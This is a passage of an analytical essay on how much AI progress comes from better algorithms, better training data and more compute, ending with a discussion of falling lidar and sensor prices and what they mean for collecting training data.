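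If frontier compute budgets grow 5× a year and nobody finds a new method, the exponents above imply that the transformer's gain over the LSTM still grows by about 1.9× a year. A study with an old baseline would count that growth as algorithmic progress. The saving is real, because a developer still using LSTMs would fall further behind each year, but it does not show that today's methods are improving or that next year's will be better.

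The earlier sum c + a + s treated the yearly gain from algorithms, a, as separate from compute growth, c. Part of a now seems to be a multiple of c. That part would continue if researchers stopped finding new methods but disappear if compute stopped growing, which counts against the frozen-compute reading.

On the share reading, there is no obviously right way to split the credit between the transformer and the larger budgets, because developers needed both to obtain the gain.

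### How far to trust the extrapolation

In a newsletter post on the first version, Epoch AI describes the extrapolation as heroic. The experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, but the results extend to 10²³. The slopes might well change beyond the tested range.

Even if they don't, the total depends heavily on small differences in the fitted exponents. Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25%, while holding the predicted error fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had measurements. The total then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they didn't hold that point fixed, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The second test is too harsh because it also changes the predictions for models they had trained. In both tests, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total.

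The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well but have published little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues followed a strong recipe from 2017 but had to adapt it. In one test, switching off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training, lowered the LSTM's error from 6.5 to 5.9. Other settings might matter as much, and better choices could narrow the gap in slopes.

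On the other hand, they may have underestimated how much of the progress depends on scale. They count mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2× gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates it at 7× for 10²² FLOP and the other at 20× for 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates are hard to reconcile with each other, but both are well above 2×.

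The experiments also did not cover training data or post-training, which may matter more for recent models. Forethought thinks the gain from reasoning training probably depends strongly on scale. The usual method rewards a model for correct answers, so the model must already succeed some of the time, and small models often don't. But no one has measured this gain at different scales in the way it was done for transformers and LSTMs.

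The evidence therefore seems fairly good that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but poor on how large that advantage has become. I think it is strong enough to rule out assuming by default that algorithmic gains are independent of scale.

### What happens if compute stops growing

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn the idea into a simple model. Their paper is mainly about whether AI systems could speed up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating, and the usual starting point for such work is

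capability = A × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Either input can make up for the other, so unlimited progress is possible with fixed compute as long as A keeps rising. As an extreme alternative, they propose

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms now help only while there is enough compute to take advantage of them. Suppose A and T both start at 100:

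| Change | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Double algorithms only | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Double compute only | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Double both | 40,000 | 40,000 |

If compute is fixed at T, capability cannot exceed T². Progress may continue for a while, because algorithms may start below that limit, but it eventually stops. If algorithms are fixed instead, more compute keeps improving capability. If the world resembled the second formula, the frozen-compute reading would be false in the long run.

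Cunningham and colleagues consider it conclusive that the first formula is wrong, which is a strong claim to base on such small models. They don't claim that the second is right, and they respond to the pessimistic conclusion by suggesting that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing. Developers who expect much larger budgets have good reason to look for such methods. Those with fixed budgets would have no use for them and no way to test them, so they might look for ways to get more out of small training runs instead, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that what people invent depends partly on the inputs they expect to have.

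The reply is plausible, and it weakens any prediction about a world with frozen compute that is based on the years when compute grew fastest. But it doesn't show that the small-scale methods exist. Epoch AI's newsletter post expresses doubt, arguing that if large gains at fixed compute were easy to find, somebody would probably have found them already.

Forethought also thinks the past is a poor guide here and could mislead in either direction. It suggests that each scale of compute has its own set of possible improvements, which researchers can explore once they have enough compute to run experiments at that scale. Measured progress at fixed compute was slower than people had believed, which is a reason to expect less progress if compute is frozen. But if compute is frozen at a much higher level, researchers might have a larger set of improvements to explore than any so far.

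### Speed contests

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, is a deliberate attempt to make progress without a bigger model or more data. Participants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 until it reaches a fixed error on a fixed collection of web text. Everyone uses eight Nvidia chips of the same type, and the fastest run holds the record. Participants publish their methods and training curves, so the contest is unusually well documented.

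In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that the records reduced the training compute needed by a factor of roughly 30. Almost all of the time saved came from doing fewer operations, while faster software and better use of the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1. Changes to the network's design seem to have contributed most, though the breakdown is approximate because an AI model sorted the records into categories and helped estimate the operations.

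Gundlach treats the contest as a proxy for progress since GPT-2 appeared in 2019, which gives about 1.6× a year. This rate depends heavily on the start date, because the records were set between 2024 and 2026, and a 30-fold gain in two years would be more than 5× a year. The seven-year period is fairer if participants were mostly applying ideas that had accumulated since 2019, and the two-year period is fairer if they were mostly inventing new ones.

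The slower rate is close to the 1.58× a year that Gundlach derives from the first version of the experimental paper. That version implied a total gain of 155× for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which he spreads over 2012 to 2023. Forethought assigns the same total to 2017 to 2025, which would be 1.9× a year. The agreement is worse for 2019 to 2023, where the experiments predict a gain of 2.85× and the contest's average rate implies 6.77×. Gundlach suspects that the experiments missed some innovations and that some of the contest's tricks are too specialised to count.

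The tricks weaken this evidence. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of them are unlikely to work for larger models. Participants have also spent two years optimising for a single target. Still, the methods brought similar gains in a model with 1.5 billion weights, about twelve times larger, so they can't all be specific to the small model.

Cunningham and colleagues give a higher figure in passing. They say better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. This figure measures time instead of operations, and it need not hold the model and data fixed as the speedrun does.

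Algorithms therefore do improve at a fixed scale, which supports the weaker claim that they can advance AI without more compute. But a gain of 1.6× a year is only about 0.2 orders of magnitude, while frontier training compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. On this evidence, better network designs and training methods alone would not replace the contribution of more compute.

### A better model from less compute

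GPT-5 looks like a counterexample because it outperforms GPT-4.5 despite probably using less training compute. Both are frontier models from the same company, so this comparison isn't limited by small scale, as the speedrun is, or confounded by differences between developers.

GPT-5's training run was smaller than its predecessor's, but this is weak evidence about what would happen if compute stopped growing. GPT-5 relies on reasoning, which earlier and much smaller models probably could not have learned to use well. Epoch AI's newsletter post suggests that training GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time, even if somebody had thought of it. If so, GPT-5 benefited from a method that became worthwhile only after years of growth in compute.

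Comparisons of this kind can also leave out some of the compute that made a model possible. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Estimates usually count only the compute that went into the new model. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute, but it could not have existed without the larger model. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, a reasoning model released before GPT-5, from GPT-4.5. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did anything similar with GPT-5.

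Distillation cannot replace growth in compute at the frontier in the same way. If the largest model trained so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation may reproduce its abilities with less compute, but it does not by itself give a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP a more capable model.

### The compute needed to find new methods

A smaller final training run also doesn't mean that a company is using less compute overall. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. They report similar proportions for some Chinese developers. They also report that the world's total stock of AI chips is growing by about 3.3× a year. OpenAI could therefore have trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 while using much more compute to find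 out how to train it.

It is unclear how much of that experimental compute is necessary. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative cost of researchers and compute to try to estimate whether additional researchers can make up for a lack of compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

Some discoveries seem to need large experiments. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and data is a well-documented case. Later researchers traced its error partly to the small models in the original experiments. Developers who followed the rule would have wasted more compute as their budgets grew.

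More compute can also make a good idea easier to recognise. At small scale, a new method may be only slightly better than an old one that researchers have tuned for years, and a mediocre implementation can hide the difference. If the new method's advantage grows with compute, then at large scale it outperforms the old one even when implemented badly. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. A clumsy version might then be 100 times more efficient than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, and researchers would almost certainly notice the improvement.

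Small experiments can still help find methods whose advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues needed only three days on eight older Nvidia chips for their final experiments, and the difference in slopes was already visible. In the first version's results, the transformer's advantage grew from about 6× to 26× within the range they tested. But they knew in hindsight which two designs to compare. A researcher in 2016 would have had to run the same kind of test on many unsuccessful ideas as well.

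Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could measure this dependence by giving research teams randomly assigned amounts of staff and computing power. Because that would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

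## How much of the algorithmic gain comes from better data

Researchers usually credit algorithms with any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. That includes gains from anything they haven't measured separately, such as better training data.

Suppose two developers train identical networks on 100 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), one using random web pages and the other using clearly written explanations. Both use the same amount of compute, since that doesn't depend on the text's content. If the model trained on clearer text is newer and scores higher, researchers comparing the two will count the improvement as algorithmic progress, even though the algorithms are the same.

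Sensors can affect what a model learns only through its data, so if better data explained almost none of the algorithmic gain, cheaper sensors could not explain much of it either. They might still have helped by giving developers more recordings, which would let them train for longer without repeating any, but that would count as growth in compute.

### Old and new models on old and new data

An experiment from September 2026 tries to separate the effect of better data from that of better model recipes, meaning the network's design and the way training adjusts its weights. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one openly published recipe and one public text collection. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the newest was that of OLMo-2, from the research institute Ai2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked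 to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger and more carefully filtered.

The researchers trained combinations of recipes and collections with five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They also searched for the best split of each budget between network size and amount of text.

They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They couldn't use prediction error because some collections are easier to predict than others. They then used the scores to calculate the compute-equivalent gain of the newer recipes and collections over the oldest.

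| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× (1.19× to 1.29×) |
| Newer text collection | 12.0× | 1.51× (1.45× to 1.57×) |
| Both | about 15×, from the yearly rate | 1.57× (1.49× to 1.65×) |

About two thirds of the algorithmic gain, measured in orders of magnitude, came from better data, which contributed 1.08 compared with 0.57 from the model recipe. As multipliers, the data gain is 3.24 times the recipe gain.

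That division is only approximate. If the two gains were independent, changing both would give a gain of about 44× (12.0 × 3.7), but the joint rate compounds to only about 15×. The researchers still consider the gains mostly independent, because separate effects for recipe and collection explain 88% of the variation in scores among the 49 combinations. The other 12% could reflect some overlap, and they trained each combination only once.

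The joint rate is also far below the 3× a year in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which would compound to about 730× over six years. Much of the difference probably comes from what the experiment left out. Its oldest recipe was already a transformer, so it missed the switch from LSTMs, and its training runs were too small to show gains that appear mainly at large scale. Every run used the same tokenizer and handled at most 2,048 tokens at a time, which hides improvements in tokenization and context length. The experiment also did not test synthetic data or material written by experts.

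They warn that other recipes, collections or benchmarks would have given different numbers. For example, models trained on the Pile, which includes patents, legal opinions, medical papers and parliamentary proceedings, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. A benchmark of general multiple-choice questions gives a model few chances to use what it learned from a patent, so this result doesn't necessarily mean the Pile is worse data.

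Another weakness is that the researchers mostly tuned only the peak learning rate, so they think the uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their intervals indicate.

They also suspect that data quality matters less for larger models. Bad text takes up capacity that a small model can't spare, while a large model may have enough to learn from the good text anyway. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run would have to repeat it many times. By contrast, many changes to training recipes since 2019 were meant to make large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and small experiments show little of their benefit.

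### Tests with more compute

Larger experiments suggest that data quality still matters well above 10¹⁹ FLOP. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li, Fang and colleagues fixed the training recipe at each scale and varied the text, with compute budgets from 2 × 10¹⁹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. They drew most of the text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens extracted from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Their main score is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing gets 0. The table shows how much the score changed when they varied one part of the data preparation. Scores are comparable only within a row.

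| What varied | Weights in the model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among four public collections | 7 billion | 34.2 | 36.9 |
| Tool for extracting text from web pages | 1 billion | 20.7 | 24.5 |
| Method of filtering for quality | 1 billion | 26.1 | 30.2 |
| Examples of good text used to train the filter | 7 billion | 34.7 | 41.0 |

The best filter was a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words. It did better than asking a language model whether each page was useful. It worked better when its examples of good text came from answers to instructions and popular posts on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five than when they came from Wikipedia. Human judgements of quality helped little in choosing text.

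Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on the filtered text. It did about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B across 53 tasks with 6.6× less training compute. A shorter run scored 5 percentage points higher than Llama 2 7B on MMLU with 7× less compute. These factors also reflect other differences between the training recipes, not just data quality. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, over 90 times what the Chinchilla rule would recommend for its size. Training a small model for that long makes sense if many people will use it, but it takes more training compute than necessary to reach a given score.

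Datasets that did well in small training runs also tended to do well in larger ones. The correlation between results at the smallest scale and results for the 7-billion-parameter models was 0.84. This suggests that developers can choose data using small experiments, but it doesn't show whether the compute saved by better data stays the same as models grow.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a larger comparison by Nvidia of models with 8 billion weights, each trained on a trillion tokens. Training each model took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 5,000 times the largest budget in the 2026 experiment. The average score on ten tasks was 53.2 with one filtered web collection, 57.0 with another and 60.1 with a third. This 7-point spread was larger than the gain from the design change the paper proposes. Frontier models use thousands of times more compute than these models, so the worry about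 scale remains, but this larger comparison seems to weaken it.

### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

According to Epoch AI, the best case for this view comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on web pages with little selection. They now use heavily processed and often synthetic text, much of it aimed at tasks they want their models to do well. They also pay a lot for data. Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

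People who favour this view also point to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have nearly the same design and training setup as Llama 2 but perform far better. The comparison is suggestive, but Qwen3 was trained on more data as well as better-targeted data, so some of the difference comes from compute. The spending figures are also hard to interpret. They show that developers value data, but AI companies spend much more on researchers and experimental compute, and part of that research is about making better data.

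Gundlach and colleagues seem to provide strong evidence against Millidge. Their total of 3,360× includes no gain from better data. Earlier research estimated that better data selection contributed at most 3×, but they considered this estimate too uncertain to include.

However, they measured progress by how well models predict text. If the test text stays the same, choosing better training text improves predictions only slightly, but can greatly improve answers to exam questions. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues also used prediction error. Better data may therefore explain little of the 3× annual gain it found, but much of the faster progress found in studies that use benchmarks. Millidge's claim could be broadly right for estimates based on benchmarks and wrong for those based on prediction error.

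Attempts to reproduce GPT-2 give another estimate. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, matched the largest GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short passage. He used fewer than 30 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and says the original training run used 100 billion. For the smallest GPT-2, the reduction in tokens was around 10×.

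Gundlach attributes much of this to how OpenAI used its data. The company trained GPT-2 on the same text many times and probably chose an inefficient balance between model size and amount of text, while Karpathy avoided both problems. Gundlach suspects that better data alone, with the amount held fixed, would save only 2× to 4×. He is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

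Repeated text probably doesn't explain the 12× gain in the 2026 experiment, because by the Chinchilla rule a run with 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains. The newer collections may instead be closer to what the ten benchmarks test. If so, the gain would be real for those benchmarks but wouldn't reliably predict gains in other abilities.

### Do the published rates measure the same thing?

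In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that three similar estimates agree by coincidence, because each number has a different cause. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues and the study of falling prices by Gundlach and Lynch both found about 3× a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× in 2025.

He thinks the 2024 figure mostly reflects the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs as compute increased. He suspects Amodei's guess involves double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips but, because they are harder to coordinate, uses only 40% of their theoretical speed instead of 60%. If its engineers get back to 60%, they might call this a 1.5× algorithmic gain. But anyone who had already counted the new chips at 60% would be counting that 1.5× twice.

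Byrnes attributes the falling prices mainly to distillation. A reader objected that distillation should lower prices only once, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes replied that the larger models being distilled keep getting better. A 40-billion-weight model distilled from a new frontier model might match a 100-billion-weight model distilled from an older one, so prices can keep falling even if the distillation method stays the same.

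Byrnes also tries to explain the roughly 600× fall in the cost of reaching GPT-2's level, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 with Karpathy's nanochat project. He suggests 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from more efficient use of chips and 8× from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but he offers them as a plausible story and did not measure the 8×.

Byrnes says he has never trained a language model and is still unsure what Amodei meant. His account of algorithmic gains also relies heavily on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. One reader listed many newer methods that those experiments did not test, including an optimizer called Muon that the reader credits with about 2×. A member of the research team replied that the paper covers only 2012 to 2023. That is a fair defence, but it means the experiments can't show that later algorithmic progress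 was slow.

The same reader pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the HellaSwag scores of two model families from 2023 with roughly a tenth of the compute and without distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data had about 20 times more text from books. Either better data or better methods could explain the result, and nobody has retrained the models in a way that would separate the two effects.

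Part of the disagreement is about whether to classify some gains as data or as algorithms. Another reader argued that synthetic data should count as algorithmic progress because better algorithms produce it. Filtering is also hard to classify, because a filter is an algorithm. On the share reading, the classification doesn't affect the comparison with compute, because either way the gain is beyond the compute used in training.

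### The compute that goes into better data

Some ways to improve data use a lot of compute outside the final training run, and most estimates don't count it. If that compute is large, part of the apparent gain from better data comes from using more compute.

Filtering is probably the way of improving data that depends least on compute. Developers remove spam, duplicates and pages that a classifier scores as poor, and a simple classifier needs little compute per page. Developers also have to train test models to find out which filter works best, and Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments with different datasets and scales. But once someone publishes a good collection, other developers can use it without repeating those experiments.

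Synthetic data is text that an AI model writes or rewrites for training another model. Epoch AI notes that, like distillation, it can make training appear to need less compute than it does, because estimates usually leave out the compute used by the larger model, called the teacher in distillation. The omission matters less when more new models share a teacher. Training DistilBERT and its teacher took 103% of the teacher's compute, but if a developer distilled ten such models from one teacher, each model's share would be about 13% of the teacher's compute.

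*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from many controlled experiments. Distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher model already exists or has other uses. Even then, the advantage disappears when the compute or text used for distillation exceeds a threshold that depends on the new model's size.

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 benchmark study and still estimated progress at 6× a year. Some undisclosed distillation may remain in their data, but the result gives reason to doubt that distillation explains most of the measured gain. Epoch AI says it isn't yet convinced the numbers add up.

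Reinforcement learning can use much more compute. Developers build an environment that gives the model a task and checks the result. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) describes the process as a kind of synthetic data generation. The model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers also pay experts to demonstrate tasks and write marking guides so that the model has some chance of success. All the attempts use compute, including the failures, and developers rarely disclose how much.

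The essay also cites the gap of only about four months between open models and the best closed ones as evidence that data drives most progress. Competitors can collect a strong model's answers through its public interface, but they can't copy its developer's private training methods in that way. This is plausible, but competitors also publish and rediscover methods.

If compute were frozen, better filtering could keep improving models, at least until developers had found most of the useful text. Synthetic data and reinforcement learning would be harder to expand because they would compete with training and experiments for the same compute.

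### Where the better data came from

The 12× gain is evidence that data matters, but cheaper sensors had little to do with it. Most of the collections in the 2026 experiment are different selections from Common Crawl, whose text was mostly typed by people, and better filters selected more useful pages from it.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes the quantity, quality and coverage of data. Quantity means more data of the kinds developers already have, and quality means better examples of the same skills. Coverage means knowledge or skills that the existing data lacks, such as how to operate the machines in a factory. Filtering mainly improves quality, while cheaper sensors would be more likely to add quantity or coverage.

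New coverage doesn't always require a sensor, though. Forethought suggests recording people's computer screens to teach AI systems how to do research, which needs only software. Existing benchmarks may also not measure the benefit of new coverage, as the poor result for the Pile suggests. Similarly, when Li and colleagues added books, Wikipedia, scientific papers and code to their best web collection, the average score fell from 31.1 to 29.9, although the same additions improved weaker collections. A test of general language skills could likewise fail to measure the value of a million hours of factory recordings.

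*The data black hole at the center of AI* gives a reason to expect little from sensory data. People who are blind or deaf receive much less of it but have the same general intelligence, so sensory data probably isn't what makes humans intelligent. This is weak evidence about AI systems, which the essay estimates need thousands to millions of times more data than people do. It is also weak evidence about physical skills, for which sight and touch are more obviously useful.

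A convincing test of the sensor claim could copy the design of the 2026 experiment. Researchers would keep the recipe and compute fixed, train some models on existing data and others on a mixture that includes new recordings, and test both on tasks where the recordings should help. They could then calculate how much compute the recordings saved. To attribute that saving to cheaper sensors, they would also need evidence that nobody would have made the recordings when sensors cost more.

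## Sensor prices and how a cheaper sensor can improve a model

A lidar unit cost up to $75,000 in the early years of driverless cars, and a large manufacturer now receives about $200 for one. That is a faster fall than in the price of computing, but the two lidar units are very different devices. The sensor is also only one of the costs of producing a recording fit to train a model.

### What a lidar costs

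The $75,000 device was the HDL-64 from the American company Velodyne. *DSCnet* (Tomasello, Sidhu et al., 2018) lists it alongside other units on sale that year, using market analysts' estimates. Prices already varied widely. Ouster's OS-1 cost $12,000, and Ibeo's Scala, which Audi was fitting to a production car, cost $600.

*Automated and Connected Driving* (Jungblut, Grube and colleagues, 2024) gives later figures. In 2017 Waymo, Google's former driverless-car project, developed a lidar that cost 90% less than the early units. By 2020 the price was around $1,000, and a 2021 forecast gave a price of about $700.

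More recently, the Chinese manufacturer Hesai earned about 1,340 yuan, or $200, per lidar in the third quarter of 2026. It shipped 729,673 lidars that quarter, according to its Hong Kong stock exchange filing, *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its lidar revenue was 978 million yuan, according to a Chinese news report on the results, 刘 (2026), *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*. Using total revenue would overstate the price because Hesai also sells robot parts.

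A year earlier, Hesai (2025) reported revenue of 795.4 million yuan on 441,398 lidars, or about 1,800 yuan each. The average therefore fell by about 26%, or slightly less if the earlier revenue included much besides lidar sales.

Part of that fall may come from a change in what customers bought. In the second quarter of 2026, product revenue rose 23% while lidar shipments rose 78%, so revenue per unit fell about 31%. Hesai's *Unaudited Financial Results for the Quarter Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) cites both lower average selling prices and a larger share of revenue from lower-margin products. If carmakers switch from an expensive model to a basic one, the average price falls even if neither model's price changes.

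The table shows how much the yearly rate depends on the starting point. The first four rows all end with the same price, Hesai's average of about $200 in the third quarter of 2026.

| Starting price | Fall per year | Units per dollar, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Velodyne HDL-64, $75,000 (2018) | 51% | 2.0× |
| Ouster OS-1, $12,000 (2018) | 39% | 1.6× |
| Ibeo Scala, $600 (2018) | 12% | 1.1× |
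| Typical lidar, $1,000 (2020) | 24% | 1.3× |
| Hesai's average, 1,800 yuan (2025) to 1,340 yuan (2026) | 26% | 1.3× |

Lidar has become cheaper faster than the 1.49× a year for AI chips if we start from either of the two expensive devices, but more slowly if we start from the Scala or the typical price in 2020. The slower rates come from the rows that compare roughly similar products, namely units for ordinary cars. So lidar probably hasn't become cheaper much faster than computing in recent years.

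### Paying less for a different device

None of these rates adjusts for quality. A chip's price-performance roughly adjusts for it by dividing operations per second by price. The nearest equivalent for lidar is the price per distance measurement, and the 2018 estimates include enough information to calculate it for five sensor models.

| Model | Price | Measurements per second | Price per 1,000 measurements per second |
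|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne HDL-64 | $75,000 | 1,300,000 | $58 |
| Velodyne HDL-32 | $30,000 | 700,000 | $43 |
| Velodyne VLP-16 | $8,000 | 300,000 | $27 |
| Robosense RS-LIDAR-32 | $16,800 | 640,000 | $26 |
| Ouster OS-1 | $12,000 | 1,310,720 | $9 |

The VLP-16 cost about a ninth as much as the HDL-64 but took less than a quarter as many measurements, so its price per measurement was about half the HDL-64's. The OS-1 matched the HDL-64's data rate at less than a sixth of the price. Chips improving at 1.49× a year would need more than four years to match that gain, yet the OS-1 and HDL-64 were on sale at the same time. Much of the apparent fall in lidar prices since 2018 might therefore depend on which product people remember.

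The Scala was cheap partly because it recorded far less of each scene than the HDL-64. It had 4 lasers instead of 64 and covered a vertical angle of 3.2 degrees instead of 26.9. Tomasello and colleagues judged its resolution too low for advanced automated driving. A researcher who replaced an HDL-64 with a Scala would have saved over $74,000.

A sensor's quality also depends on its range, accuracy and reliability, not only on how many measurements it takes per second. Engineers with field experience told Tomasello and colleagues that normal wear could make Velodyne's precisely calibrated parts lose accuracy or break. If a cheaper unit also lasts twice as long, the improvement is bigger than the drop in price alone. Hesai's accounts don't report the average range or data rate of the sensors it sold, so nobody can use them to calculate a price trend adjusted for quality.

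The prices also come from different kinds of sale. The 2018 figures are estimates for individual products, while Hesai's are averages over hundreds of thousands of units, most of them for carmakers. A university laboratory buying a single lidar is unlikely to get the carmakers' price.

### Why lidar became cheaper

*Low-cost Retina-like Robotic Lidars Based on Incommensurable Scanning* (Liu, Zhang and Hong, 2020) explains why older lidars were expensive. A conventional unit had a separate laser and detector for each horizontal line it scanned. Workers had to position each pair to within about 10 micrometres, over a range of about 5 centimetres, and glue it in place. Existing machines could not easily combine that precision with that range of movement, so the work required skilled people, and many units failed. Higher resolution was also expensive because each extra line needed another laser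 and detector and more fast electronics.

An alternative design uses one laser and one detector behind two rotating prisms, which steer the beam around the scene. Workers align only one laser with one detector. To get more measurements, the manufacturer can put six lasers and six detectors into packages about 3 millimetres across, which standard equipment can assemble.

The work had funding from Livox, which sells lidars, and it doesn't report a price for the design. But it shows that at least some of the savings could come from better engineering and not just from larger factories. It also shows why a cheap sensor can't always directly replace an expensive one. The prism lidar takes more measurements near the centre of its view than in most of the rest, and it needs about 0.8 seconds to cover 90% of the scene. In that time a car on a motorway moves more than 20 metres. Recordings from the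 two designs look different, which matters if a developer wants to train one model on both.

### From cheaper units to more recordings

For a lower price to improve a model, people first have to install more sensors. Lower prices seem to be having that effect for lidar. Hesai's shipments grew 65% in the year that its average revenue per unit fell by about a quarter.

Lidar shipments depend on more than price. Hesai attributed the move toward several lidars per car to safety requirements and new regulations for vehicles that drive themselves under some conditions. Shipments also depend on car sales. In 2026 several carmakers lowered their sales targets, and 刘 quotes Hesai's finance chief as saying that this held back shipments of lidar for driver assistance. Hesai's revenue for the quarter was below the range it had forecast in August.

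Somebody also has to keep the recordings, and sensors that process data on their own chips may not leave any. *Machine Learning Sensors* (Warden, Stewart and colleagues, 2022) proposes a person detector with just three electrical connections, two for power and one that switches on when somebody is present, so the rest of the device never receives the picture. The paper recommends this design for privacy, because people have good reason to worry about cameras and microphones in their homes.

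Storage can be an obstacle even where privacy isn't. If each lidar measurement takes 16 bytes, one hour of driving at the HDL-64's rate would produce about 75 gigabytes before compression. If every lidar that Hesai shipped in the third quarter of 2026 recorded at that rate for an hour a day, together they would produce about 55 million gigabytes daily. Actual rates will differ by model, but a carmaker would clearly have to discard most of the data.

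The total amount of data in the world has not grown especially fast by the standards of AI. Christensen and colleagues reported in 2016 that the data available per person had doubled every 40 months since 1980, or grown about 1.2× a year. The figure is old and includes data of every kind, so it is a poor guide to sensor recordings today. But the period it covers includes a decade in which, they say, the availability of sensors grew tremendously.

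### From recordings to usable training data

A thousand hours of driving along the same empty motorway add little to the first ten. Jungblut and colleagues cite a review that found many automated-driving datasets but possibly little variety in their traffic and weather. They also doubt whether collecting more data can cover everything a car might meet. Cheaper sensors add variety only if they are used in new places. A lidar on a delivery robot or a farm vehicle may give a developer more useful data than another on a commuter's car.

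Differences between sensors cause a second problem. Cameras vary in resolution, field of view and colour balance, and motion sensors vary in noise and drift. Warden and colleagues warn that a model is likely to be less accurate in use than in testing if its training data came from different hardware. Engineers can correct for this, for example by recording new examples with the final device and retraining. But companies often choose a sensor for each project by cost or availability, so they may have to repeat the correction every time. When they do, switching to new, cheaper sensors makes old recordings less useful.

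Labelling is often a large cost too. Camera footage of a street doesn't identify the pedestrians, so someone has to label them, or the developer needs a training method that works without labels.

A sensor can sometimes provide the labels for training data. Tomasello and colleagues mounted two ordinary cameras and an HDL-64 lidar on the same car, then trained a model to predict the lidar's distance measurements from the camera images. The lidar measurements served as the labels, so nobody had to label the images by hand. The model's average error was 5.77% of the true distance with one camera and 4.69% with two. For an object 20 metres away, an error of 5.77% would be a little over a metre.

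Perhaps the best reason to expect cheaper sensors to improve models is that sensors can replace human labeling as well as supply images. This works when one instrument can measure what a model should learn to predict from another's data. It doesn't work for things no instrument can measure, such as whether a pedestrian is about to cross.

The same experiment suggests that training may not need cheap sensors. Tomasello and colleagues planned for a few expensive cars to collect data and millions of ordinary cars to use the resulting model. Spread over the 78,968 samples in their dataset, the full price of the lidar comes to 95 cents per sample, and they could have used the lidar again afterwards. The high price kept lidar out of ordinary cars but did not stop a small company from training on lidar data.

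### How much a cheaper sensor lowers the error

The relevant cost for training is the cost per usable hour, which is the full cost of one hour of recordings fit for training, including labour, equipment, storage and labelling. Unusually, DNA sequencing has an official price series of roughly this kind. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. The number of genomes sequenced per dollar therefore grew 1.8× a year, faster than AI chips have improved recently. The estimate includes labour, chemicals and equipment, so it measures the cost of the data rather than the price of the machine. It excludes the cost of finding out what the sequence means, and training a model may require that information too.

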